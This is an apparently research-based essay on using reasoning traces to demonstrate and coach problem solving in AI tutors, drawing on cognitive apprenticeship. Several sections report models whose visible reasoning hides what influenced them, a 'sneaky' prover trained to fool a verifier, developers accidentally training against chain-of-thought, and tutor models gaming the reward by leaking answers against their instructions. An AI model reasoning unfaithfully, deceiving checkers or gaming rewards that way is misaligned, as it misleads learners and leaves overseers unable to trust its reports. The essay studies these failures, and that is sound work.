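Schoenfeld, whose course in mathematical problem solving was one of the three behind the framework, modeled his thinking in several ways. To introduce a heuristic, he chose a problem that suited it. In one, students had to say how reversing the order of a polynomial's coefficients affects its roots. He tried the quadratic formula, saw a suggestive similarity that he couldn't generalize, and said "I'll give this a minute or two". He then tried quadratics that were easy to factor and noticed that the new roots were the reciprocals of the originals. The proof took a few lines, and he pointed out that it "presents the results of a thought process". When the class worked on problems together, the students proposed methods and he modeled only the control, deciding which method to pursue and when to change course.

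In a prepared demonstration, the teacher already knows how to solve the problem. Schoenfeld therefore challenged his students to find difficult problems and began each class by offering to try one. Some were hard enough that the students saw him flounder. Collins and colleagues contrast this with textbook solutions and ordinary classroom demonstrations, which generally show only the successful path. Students who see only these never watch an expert search for a method or judge how the search is going. They may also take their own floundering as a sign of incompetence.

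Scardamalia and Bereiter's writing course had a similar exercise, in which students gave the teacher essay topics, often choosing ones that would be hard for her. Asked to argue that today's rock stars are more talented than the musicians of long ago, one teacher first admitted that she couldn't name a single modern rock star. She decided she couldn't argue the point, looked for a new idea, and found one by asking what "talent" means.

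A language model working on an unfamiliar problem, much like Schoenfeld working on a student's problem, has to search for a solution, and its reasoning trace may contain real dead ends. A developer who wants a model to demonstrate problem solving might therefore hope to train it on such traces.

### Why finished solutions make poor examples

Such traces are rare in written text. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argues that written solutions to simple problems, such as those in high-school algebra, follow the process that produced them, while solutions to hard problems leave out the long reasoning behind them. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even there. Training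 on such text therefore gives a model few examples of the process that Schoenfeld was trying to show his students.

Expert solutions also skip steps. In *Didactic to Constructive*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) call these omissions didactic shortcuts. A person who reads "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" can supply the algebra, but a model trained to imitate the sentence learns to leave the algebra out, although it may need to write it out to get the right result. Mendes and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model directly on expert solutions made it worse at new problems, even though it did very well on its training problems.

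They therefore have two copies of the model rewrite each solution as the model's own reasoning. One copy is given only the problem, and the other is also given the expert's solution. The first copy proposes each token, and the second replaces any token to which it gives less than a set probability. The result reads like the model's own reasoning, including some of its checks and corrections, but the expert's solution guides it.

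This creates a new problem, because the copy that has seen the solution knows where the argument must end. In one of Mendes and colleagues' examples, the model derives a result with an irrational part and then ignores that part so as to reach the correct answer. They call such moves rationalization shortcuts. To discourage them, they add a third copy that sees only the key results from the expert's solution, without the reasoning in between, and so tends to jump from one result to the next. Training then lowers

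loss = Σₜ [D(model ‖ copy with the full solution) − γ · D(model ‖ copy with results only)]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of next-token probabilities differs from another, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy that has the expert's argument and away from those of the copy that has only the conclusion.

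Mendes and colleagues used expert solutions to train two models. The first, a 7-billion-parameter model, received solutions to 417 competition problems that it had failed in 32 attempts, and the second received 669 Olympiad proofs written by a coach. They report gains of 10% to 25% in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Performance fell when they gave the model only the final answer and trained it on the reasoning it made up to reach that answer, so the expert's argument contributed something that the answer alone couldn't.

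For a human learner, the filled-in steps could improve on the original. But the search is less genuine, because a model given the solution can write "let me check that" when nothing is in doubt, so these traces resemble Schoenfeld's prepared demonstrations more than his unprepared ones.

### Whether experts can write their thinking down

Asking experts for their thinking instead of their solutions may still miss some of their strategies. Collins and colleagues doubt that experts can state all the strategies they use, and some may be too closely tied to the problem at hand to describe separately. An expert can easily say "try small cases," but it is harder to give a rule for which cases to try and when to stop.

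Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, came close to testing this. They recruited former math contest competitors, by then students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail. The volunteers' solutions went through four versions. The second added headings such as "But wait..." where the solver had hit an obstacle. The third added a section on special cases, which almost exactly matches Schoenfeld's heuristic. By the fourth, the researchers had noticed that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem, so conclusions come before the steps that led to them.

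The researchers fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 5.5%, 5.0%, 3.9% and 4.5% respectively. When they trained it instead on 50 traces that a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had written for the same problems, accuracy was 19.3%. With only 20 such traces, it was still 17.1%.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to the humans. QwQ comes from the same family as the model being trained, so its style may have been easier for that model to absorb. The researchers also generated 512 attempts at each problem and picked a correct one. And people might learn far more from the volunteers' solutions than the model did. Still, the volunteers were skilled, willing and told to leave nothing out, and their solutions lacked whatever made QwQ's traces effective. Du and colleagues couldn't identify what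 that was, but they remain optimistic that carefully curated human reasoning could work.

Schoenfeld's students heard him think while he was still stuck, rather than hearing a solution composed afterwards. A developer could try something similar by recording experts as they solve unfamiliar problems aloud and training a model on the transcripts, including the false starts. The transcripts would still miss anything the experts couldn't put into words, but they would keep the steps in their original order.

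### What a model learns from a trace

Some of what helps a model in a trace is fairly easy to name. Gandhi and colleagues studied four behaviours that also appear in human problem solving:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking a problem into manageable steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the desired result.

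Verification and backtracking are close to what Collins and colleagues mean by control.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of about 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models received the same reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. They started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown much more of all four behaviours before training, so reinforcement learning had more to strengthen.

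The researchers then prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Countdown traces that contained the behaviours, fine-tuned Llama on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. With traces of placeholder text of the same length, it reached only roughly 30% to 35%, so length alone didn't explain the improvement. Traces that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

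This last result is easy to overstate, because the wrong solutions only prepared the model for reinforcement learning, which then rewarded correct answers. They seem to have given the model habits of search that reinforcement learning could select from. The models were also small and the game narrow, although Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement by further training Llama, before the Countdown stage, on mathematical web text rich in the behaviours.

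When Llama's examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. The change in Qwen's traces matters more for modeling. At first Qwen would write that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later it mostly tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. This earned the reward just as well, but a learner reading the later traces would see the attempts without the model's judgements of them.

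In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) asked whether models trained on reasoning traces learn the reasoning or just its style. In 17,000 successful traces, they identified "pivots", phrases that mark a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "What if". They then instructed GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, to solve problems using these pivots, and kept the traces that ended in correct answers. They also collected an equal number of traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A third set contained GPT-4o's traces altered to end in wrong answers, and a fourth contained questions and answers without traces. The table gives the percentage of competition problems from MATH500 that three models solved after training.

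| Examples used for fine-tuning | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Ministral (8B) | Qwen2.5 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o traces altered to end in wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o traces with correct answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

Training on the imitation traces produced most of the improvement that the real ones did for the two smaller models, and about half of it for the largest. On AIME 2024, a harder contest, Qwen went from 16.7% to 46.7% after training on GPT-4o's traces, although GPT-4o solved only 13.3%, or 16.7% when told to use the pivots. Qwen probably learned from the traces to keep searching and checking, and applied this to mathematics it already knew, since it can't have learned to solve those problems by copying a model that failed at most of them.

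"Style over substance" overstates these results, however. Lippmann and Yang acknowledge that the altered traces still contain correct reasoning up to the final answer, so the experiment didn't test style without substance. Correct endings also helped a great deal, by 16 points for Llama. Style isn't always enough, either. When Du and colleagues had an ordinary model insert checks and reflections into finished solutions, training on the edited versions brought no meaningful improvement over the originals. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but one plausible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote its pivots while solving the problem, when a "Wait" could still change what came next.

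That difference matters even more for a human learner. "Wait, let me double-check" demonstrates control only if the reader can see what prompted the doubt and what the check settled. A developer can easily count such phrases, but a high count doesn't mean the trace demonstrates anything.

### Rewarding an explanation for helping a student

Examples aren't the only way to train a model to demonstrate. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, built a reward for explanations. They argue that good teachers needn't discover theorems from scratch, but must turn available solutions into instructive explanations. Their student is another language model, and the reward works as follows:

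1. The teacher model receives a question and its solution, and writes an explanation connecting the two.
2. A program places this explanation between the question and the solution, as though it were the student's own reasoning.
3. The program records the probability that the student gives to each token of the solution after reading the question and the explanation.
4. For each token of the explanation, it also compares the teacher's probabilities with those of the student, which hasn't seen the solution.
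5. It combines the two measurements into one number.

In symbols,

reward = r_SS − λ · r_KL

r_SS = average log-probability of the solution's tokens + α · (the lowest of them)

r_KL = average divergence over the explanation's tokens + α · (the highest of them)

Here λ is 3 and α is 0.01. The first term, r_SS, is high when the student gives the solution a high probability after reading the explanation. If it were the whole reward, the teacher could score well by repeating the solution, without teaching the student any method. The second term, r_KL, penalizes this because a student that has seen only the question would give the solution a low probability. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9. If the student gives it 0.6, the divergence is about 0.2, treating all other tokens as one alternative. If the student gives it 0.01, the divergence is about 3.8. The terms with α make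 it harder for a long, easy explanation to offset one confusing step.

For the sum of fractions, an explanation that opened with n/(n + 1) would probably receive a large penalty. One that first worked out 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 would make the formula easy to predict. To this extent, the reward favours explanations in which each step follows from the one before, as in a good think-aloud.

It also worked well for the models. Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three math and science benchmarks after training on the explanations, up from 39.2%. Students trained on edited traces from DeepSeek-R1 reached 46.6%, although R1 is nearly a hundred times the size of the teacher that wrote the explanations. Cetin and colleagues also generated 16 explanations for every question, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. The correlation between rank and the students'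 later scores was above 0.89. The students took these tests without explanations to help them, so their scores correspond to unassisted performance in human learners. This goes further than the work of Scarlatos and colleagues, who based a reward for tutors on a simulated student's next response but didn't check it against later performance.

But all of these students were language models, and a reward based on a model's expectations may not reflect what a person would expect. The identity 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) has almost certainly appeared many times in the training data of any model with much mathematical training. Such a model would assign a high probability to the opening of the polished proof, so the penalty would be small exactly where a beginner gets lost. A developer could use a student model with less mathematical knowledge, but its gaps would have to match the learner's,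 and those vary from learner to learner.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) provides some evidence that the traces that work best for training models can be hard for people to follow. The researchers fine-tuned four models on several kinds of trace to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, while traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts were among the least useful. The researchers then showed each kind of trace to 25 people, who rated five examples on five-point scales. R1's traces scored 3.46 for how easy they were to follow step by step, compared with 4.54 for short summaries of them and 4.84 for the program's traces. People also found R1's traces much more mentally demanding than the program's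 (4.65 against 2.31).

These are ratings, and a trace that is easy to follow may not teach much. People might also prefer explanations from a model trained with Cetin and colleagues' reward to R1's traces, since the R1 traces that scored badly on that reward often contained jokes or appeals to a calculator that the model didn't have. Until someone tests human learners after they have studied those explanations, we know only that the reward can train a model to teach other models well.

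Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning traces to improve the model's performance and produce explanations for users separately. This would spare readers R1's rambling. For modeling, though, a separate explanation has to keep the choices and at least some of the dead ends, or it becomes another polished solution. A separate explanation also isn't written while the model is still looking for the answer, which seemed to be the one advantage a raw trace had over a textbook. Even a raw trace, however, may not report the reasoning that produced the result.

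## Whether the reasoning shown is the reasoning used

An apprentice tailor can watch the sewing itself, but someone reading a language model's reasoning trace has to assume that the text reflects whatever process produced the answer. Modeling, the demonstration step of cognitive apprenticeship, depends on this assumption, since learners trust a demonstrated method mainly because it seems to have just solved a problem.

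### Three separate properties

Displayed reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer. It is legible if a reader can follow and check it. It has teaching value if the reader can later do better on new problems without the text. Each property can occur without the other two.

Shown reasoning can be faithful, checkable or useful for teaching without being the other two. A complete log of the positions a chess program examined before moving is faithful, but it runs to millions of lines, which nobody could follow or learn to play better from. If a model finds n/(n + 1) in an answer key and presents the induction proof for the sum of fractions as its working, a reader can check the proof in a minute, but the proof isn't how the model got the formula and won't help the reader find the next one. A singing teacher may help a pupil sing better by telling her to send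 the sound out through the top of her head, although nobody actually does this and the pupil can't check it.

### What human experts report

Human teachers don't always report their thinking accurately either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked.

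Nisbett and Wilson also recount an older experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning.

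K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud as they work can report the thoughts they are attending to, and that this mostly slows them down without changing what they do. Asking them for reasons, especially afterwards, may lead them to supply a plausible cause, and asking them to explain themselves as they go can change their thinking. This favours Schoenfeld's unprepared problems over solutions written up later, but even a live demonstration isn't a pure report, because a teacher who thinks aloud for a class is also explaining.

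A reasoning trace looks like thinking aloud because the model writes it before the answer. To test whether it is, researchers have used a method similar to Maier's swinging-cord experiment.

### Planting a hint

The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention this. The measure is

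faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They added six types of hint to questions from two standard tests, one of general academic knowledge and one of graduate-level science. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so readers couldn't take length as a sign of faithfulness. Reinforcement learning on correct answers made the traces somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off.

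Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints included an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, and what looked like an answer key left in the question's metadata. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and a judge model classified the traces as acknowledging them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. Models were least likely to acknowledge the hint about an earlier answer (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge a hint presented as stolen (79.4%).

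These higher numbers don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in this one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The measured rate also depends on the choice of judge. Young's second method, which began with a search for telltale phrases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the judge model. Any mention of the professor satisfied the phrase search, whereas the judge model had to decide whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. A trace can mention the hint and still misreport its role, for example by including "the professor thinks it's C, but let me work it out" before arguing for C.

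Young also found, by a rough keyword count, that about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a learner who read only the answer would usually not find out about the hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An answer key in a tutoring model's instructions is a very helpful hint, so the model may well present its derivation as though it had worked without the key.

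*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time.

Hint tests catch only one kind of failure. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

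- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it, which hint tests can detect.
- The model needs to write the trace to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers look for this by altering the trace and seeing whether performance suffers as it should.
- The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers look for this by paraphrasing the trace and checking whether performance drops.

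No leading developer publishes results that cover all three. Davies and Bearman also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported growing difficulty in monitoring the reasoning of their newest models.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticize tests that look for failures because stronger models stop making the detectable ones. Their own test starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different question. It does this once with the first model's explanation and once without. The score is

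gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and measured how much a model's explanations helped five models predict its answers. They defined the gain as the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five of the models making predictions.

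This test is closer than a hint test to what modeling requires, since a learner also has to apply the explanation to the next case. But the learner wants to know how to solve the next problem, which is different from predicting what the model will say about it. The questions also had only two possible answers and didn't require the long search that Schoenfeld demonstrated.

### Rewards and the wording of a trace

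A verifiable reward for the final answer leaves the wording of the trace free to change. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure how far a model π has moved from human writing as

drift(π) = average over prompts x of D(human writing given x ‖ π given x)

where D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence and "writing" covers both the trace and the answer. They prove that supervised fine-tuning puts a finite limit on drift and that a reward for correct answers alone puts none. A mild case of drift is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. In a more serious one, a small model trained on word problems confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

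They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. To earn the highest reward, a model must put all its probability on the right answer, and since people sometimes err, this counts as drift even if every trace remains plain English. The proof therefore doesn't show that the best problem solvers must become unreadable. Sullivan and Koller accept this but reply that if an ordinary human trace led to the right answer where people usually fail, its words would no longer mean what they used to. That reply works only for problems that people usually get wrong, which a school tutor seldom meets. In their experiments, drift appeared when models had to learn something new, not when training drew out what they could already do.

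Developers could reward the visible reasoning itself, but raters or judge models would then reward whatever looks good to them. If a trace that admits to a guess scores lower than one that doesn't, training will make admissions rarer, whether or not the model guesses less often. Readers may then learn less about how the model reached its answer, even if the trace reads better.

Developers therefore generally try to keep rewards away from traces, but they sometimes fail. The safety organisation Redwood Research describes several lapses at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI had a similar accident and concluded that it had probably done little harm. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's investigation, broadly agreed, and estimated that the evidence had removed 80% of its own concern.

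Developers who want a model to demonstrate problem solving can reward its reasoning traces for looking clear, but the traces may then stop reporting the reasoning the model used. If developers leave the traces alone, the traces won't be written for a learner.

### Training solutions to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answer. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on. This is evidence against the idea that a model's solutions stay readable when the problems are easy.

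Their alternative is a game played in rounds. A small model, the verifier, first learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A much larger model, the prover, then writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that it rates as correct. The next round starts with a new verifier, which trains on the latest deceptive solutions as well as the earlier ones. A convincing style alone soon stops earning reward, because the sneaky prover can imitate it and later verifiers learn to discount it.

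By the end of this training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as those the model had written beforehand, and more of the solutions were right. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The game worked with a verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by training computation, but became unstable with a verifier a tenth of that size. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were again hard to read.

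Kirchner and colleagues state that legibility, as they define it, does not depend on how the model reasoned. Their contractors judged solutions, and nobody asked them to solve a new problem afterwards. Rewarding solutions for being easy to check may even work against modeling. The polished proof for the sum of fractions is very easy to check, but it was a poor demonstration.

The follow-up paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), trains one model to solve problems and then a second, the translator, to rewrite the solutions in checkable form without changing the answers. This is meant to avoid the legibility tax, but the text shown then comes from a model that didn't solve the problem and can leave out the solver's false starts.

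In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) come a little closer to measuring how useful a trace is for teaching. They give a weak model longer and longer opening parts of a strong model's trace and check whether it can finish the problem from each. Across 84,396 traces from 12 models, the more accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy but eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. But the weak model can see the partial trace throughout, so the test measures how well it performs with help.

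Human readers have trouble with the parts of a trace that modeling depends on. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of people looking for errors in traces, participants complained of length and repetition and struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the reasoning included corrections or branches. Corrections and branches were also the point of Schoenfeld's demonstrations, but he was in the room and could tell his students which moments mattered.

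### Summaries in place of traces

Many learners can't see a raw trace. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model summarizes it, and on the newer models developers receive no thinking text unless they request that summary. If they ask Claude to put its internal reasoning in the answer instead, it may refuse. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, returned its full thinking, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

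Google likewise offers "thought summaries" for Gemini, which it describes as synthesized versions of the raw thoughts. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the developer forum thread *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, says summaries appear only on request. Anyone can read the raw traces of OpenAI's open-weight models, but in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells developers not to show them to end users. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for such caution: competitors could train their own models on the traces, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

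A good summary could still be useful for modeling, as the abbreviated replay that Collins and colleagues wanted for reflection. But a general-purpose summarizer might not keep the important decisions. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample summary for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which gives an instruction to use the Euclidean algorithm, three lines of division and the result, 21. The problem is so easy that there may have been nothing else to report. For a harder problem, a summary in this style would give a textbook solution without the decisions that led to it.

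Readers are also poor judges of what a summary has lost. Bhambri and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. Summaries of DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 4.53 out of 5. Traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts scored highest, at 4.86, though they didn't record any model's thinking. People apparently felt they understood the model's reasons when they had read a clear argument for its answer.

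A tutoring product built on one of these models can still prompt it for a worked explanation, but the model is again writing up a problem it has already solved.

### Whether an unfaithful demonstration can still teach

It may not matter much whether the reasoning a model shows is the reasoning it used. A mathematics student wants to learn mathematics, not how a language model works, and an argument is valid or invalid regardless of how its author arrived at it. A teacher who looked up the solution last night can still show the class how one might have found it, and the class may learn a great deal.

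Experiments with models as learners support this reply. The teacher models of Cetin and colleagues were given the solution, so their explanations can't have reported how they found it, yet models trained on those explanations did better on later tests without help. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), an earlier paper by Bhambri's group, reports that a model could write a correct trace and still give a wrong answer. Together with the success of DeepSeek-R1's hard-to-follow traces as training examples, this finding makes the argument too broad, because it separates teaching value from soundness as well as from faithfulness, and nobody would conclude that human students should study confusing or incorrect arguments.

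For human learners, the reply holds only if the demonstration is sound, so someone has to check it. In the hint tests, models switched to wrong answers, and when a model's trace concealed the hint's role, the model had to justify the wrong answer some other way. An expert might spot the flaw in such a justification, but beginners are the least able to do so. If a tutor's demonstrations aren't faithful, they at least need to be legible in Kirchner and colleagues' sense, so that errors are visible, and a competent checker should review them before the learner sees them.

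The reply is also stronger for steps than for decisions. A line of algebra can be checked on its own. "It's getting messier, so I'll try small cases" is a judgement about when to give up on a method, and the evidence for it is that the change of plan worked. If the model knew the formula from the start, the change of plan was bound to work, so its success doesn't show that the judgement was good. The think-aloud for the sum of fractions would read the same whether or not the model knew the formula. A learner taught with such demonstrations might come to expect that dead ends are short and second ideas usually right.

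This objection is limited, because there can be other reasons to trust a strategy. Trying small cases is good advice because it has helped many people who didn't know the answer, and a made-up demonstration can still teach it. Faithfulness matters more when the strategy is untested, or when the demonstration is meant to teach how to judge the particular problem.

A direct test with people would compare two sets of demonstrations, equally sound and equally easy to follow. One set would come from solvers who were searching for the answer, and the other from solvers who already had it and invented a search to fit. Each learner would study one set and later solve new problems alone. The invented searches would probably teach just as well when the new problems resembled the old ones. If they teach less well, the difference should appear on problems where the obvious approach fails and the learner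 has to decide when to abandon it.

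## Coaching: feedback on the learner's own attempt

A coach responds to the learner's own attempt, whereas a demonstration is the same for everyone who watches it. Collins and colleagues want coaching to be "immediately related to specific events or problems" in the learner's attempt. The coach may point out something the learner hasn't noticed, or remind her of something she knows but has overlooked. For example, if a pupil is supposed to summarize a text but starts retelling it paragraph by paragraph, the coach might remind him that a summary has to fit the whole text into a sentence or two.

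Suppose a learner working on the sum of fractions tries small cases and writes 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/8, adding the numerators and the denominators. A coach might ask whether 2/8 is more or less than the 1/2 she started with. That question makes sense only as a response to what she wrote, and it leaves her to find the mistake.

### Coaching and scaffolding

A teacher using scaffolding would instead do part of this learner's work, perhaps by finding the first three totals and leaving the learner to look for a pattern.

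Dennen's handbook chapter, *Cognitive Apprenticeship in Educational Practice*, finds no standard taxonomy of coaching and scaffolding. Some writers count coaching as a form of scaffolding, Collins and colleagues count scaffolding as an aspect of coaching, and others treat the two as separate. A single reply can also be both coaching and scaffolding, as "Put them over 6 first" is, because it responds to the learner's error and does some of her work.

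The distinction between coaching and scaffolding is still useful to a developer because the two require different knowledge. A coach has to find what went wrong in an attempt they can read. A teacher who scaffolds also has to judge what the learner could do alone and when to stop helping.

### Training a tutor on whole conversations

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used reinforcement learning without human ratings to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to tutor mathematics. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model, solved about a quarter of the problems unaided, while the tutor could solve about two thirds. The student opened roughly half of the conversations with an attempt, as coaching requires, and the tutor opened the rest.

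For each problem, training went as follows:

1. The tutor and the student held eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns.
2. After each conversation, the student wrote eight final solutions. The share that were correct is the solve rate, r_sol.
3. A third model judged the conversation four times, twice for answer leakage and twice for style. The verdict, r_ped, was 1 if all four judgements accepted the conversation and 0 otherwise.
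4. GRPO compared the eight rewards and made the tutor's side of the better conversations more likely.

Apart from some auxiliary rewards for format and length, the reward was

reward = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

The penalty for a rejected conversation is λ. Suppose the tutor gives the solution away in one conversation, so the solve rate is 1.0 and the verdict is 0. In another, it guides the student, who then succeeds 60% of the time, and the verdict is 1. The reward is 1 − λ for the first conversation and 0.6 for the second. Training therefore favours leaking the solution until λ reaches 0.4, where the rewards are equal, and favours guidance above that.

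In general, the penalty must exceed the amount leaking adds to the solve rate. Since solve rates lie between 0 and 1, with any λ above 1 every accepted conversation scores higher than every rejected one, even if the accepted one barely helped the student.

A large penalty can therefore reinforce poor tutoring. In a third example conversation, the tutor withholds the answer but asks useless questions, so the solve rate is 0.2 and the verdict is 1. At λ = 0.5, the leaking, guiding and useless conversations have GRPO advantages of about +0.4, +1.0 and −1.4, so training discourages the useless one most. At λ = 1.5, the advantages are about −1.3, +1.1 and +0.2. Training now makes the useless conversation more likely, merely because it scores higher than the rejected, leaking one.

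Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with several values of λ and tested them on 500 new problems, using a judge from a different model family.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
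| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 33.1 | 35.2 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 |

A higher penalty generally reduced leakage but also lowered the solve rate. However, λ = 1.25 did better than λ = 1.0 on both measures, and small differences between neighbouring settings probably mean little. The method is cheap, at about $400 of computing per run. A small model trained this way leaked far less than GPT-4o, but its student gained somewhat less.

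### Answer leakage as a way to game the reward

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate at which the tutor leaked the answer, even though its instructions said never to reveal it. This happened because the student is tested after the conversation on the same problem, with the whole conversation in view, and can copy any answer the tutor gave. A copied answer counts toward the solve rate as much as one the student understands, and telling the student the answer is the easiest way to raise that rate.

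A penalty only deters leakage that the judge can recognize. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that tutors trained with a low penalty often found shortcuts such as asking the student "2+3=?", which leaves the student only a sum to do.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard this is to judge. A student presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and gets 9, and the problem asks what the answer should have been. The student entered 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained at λ = 0.75 wrongly gives the answer as 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and praises the student for repeating 81. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this as good guidance. Their example of bad teaching on the same problem is a DeepSeek model that solves everything itself and gets the correct answer.

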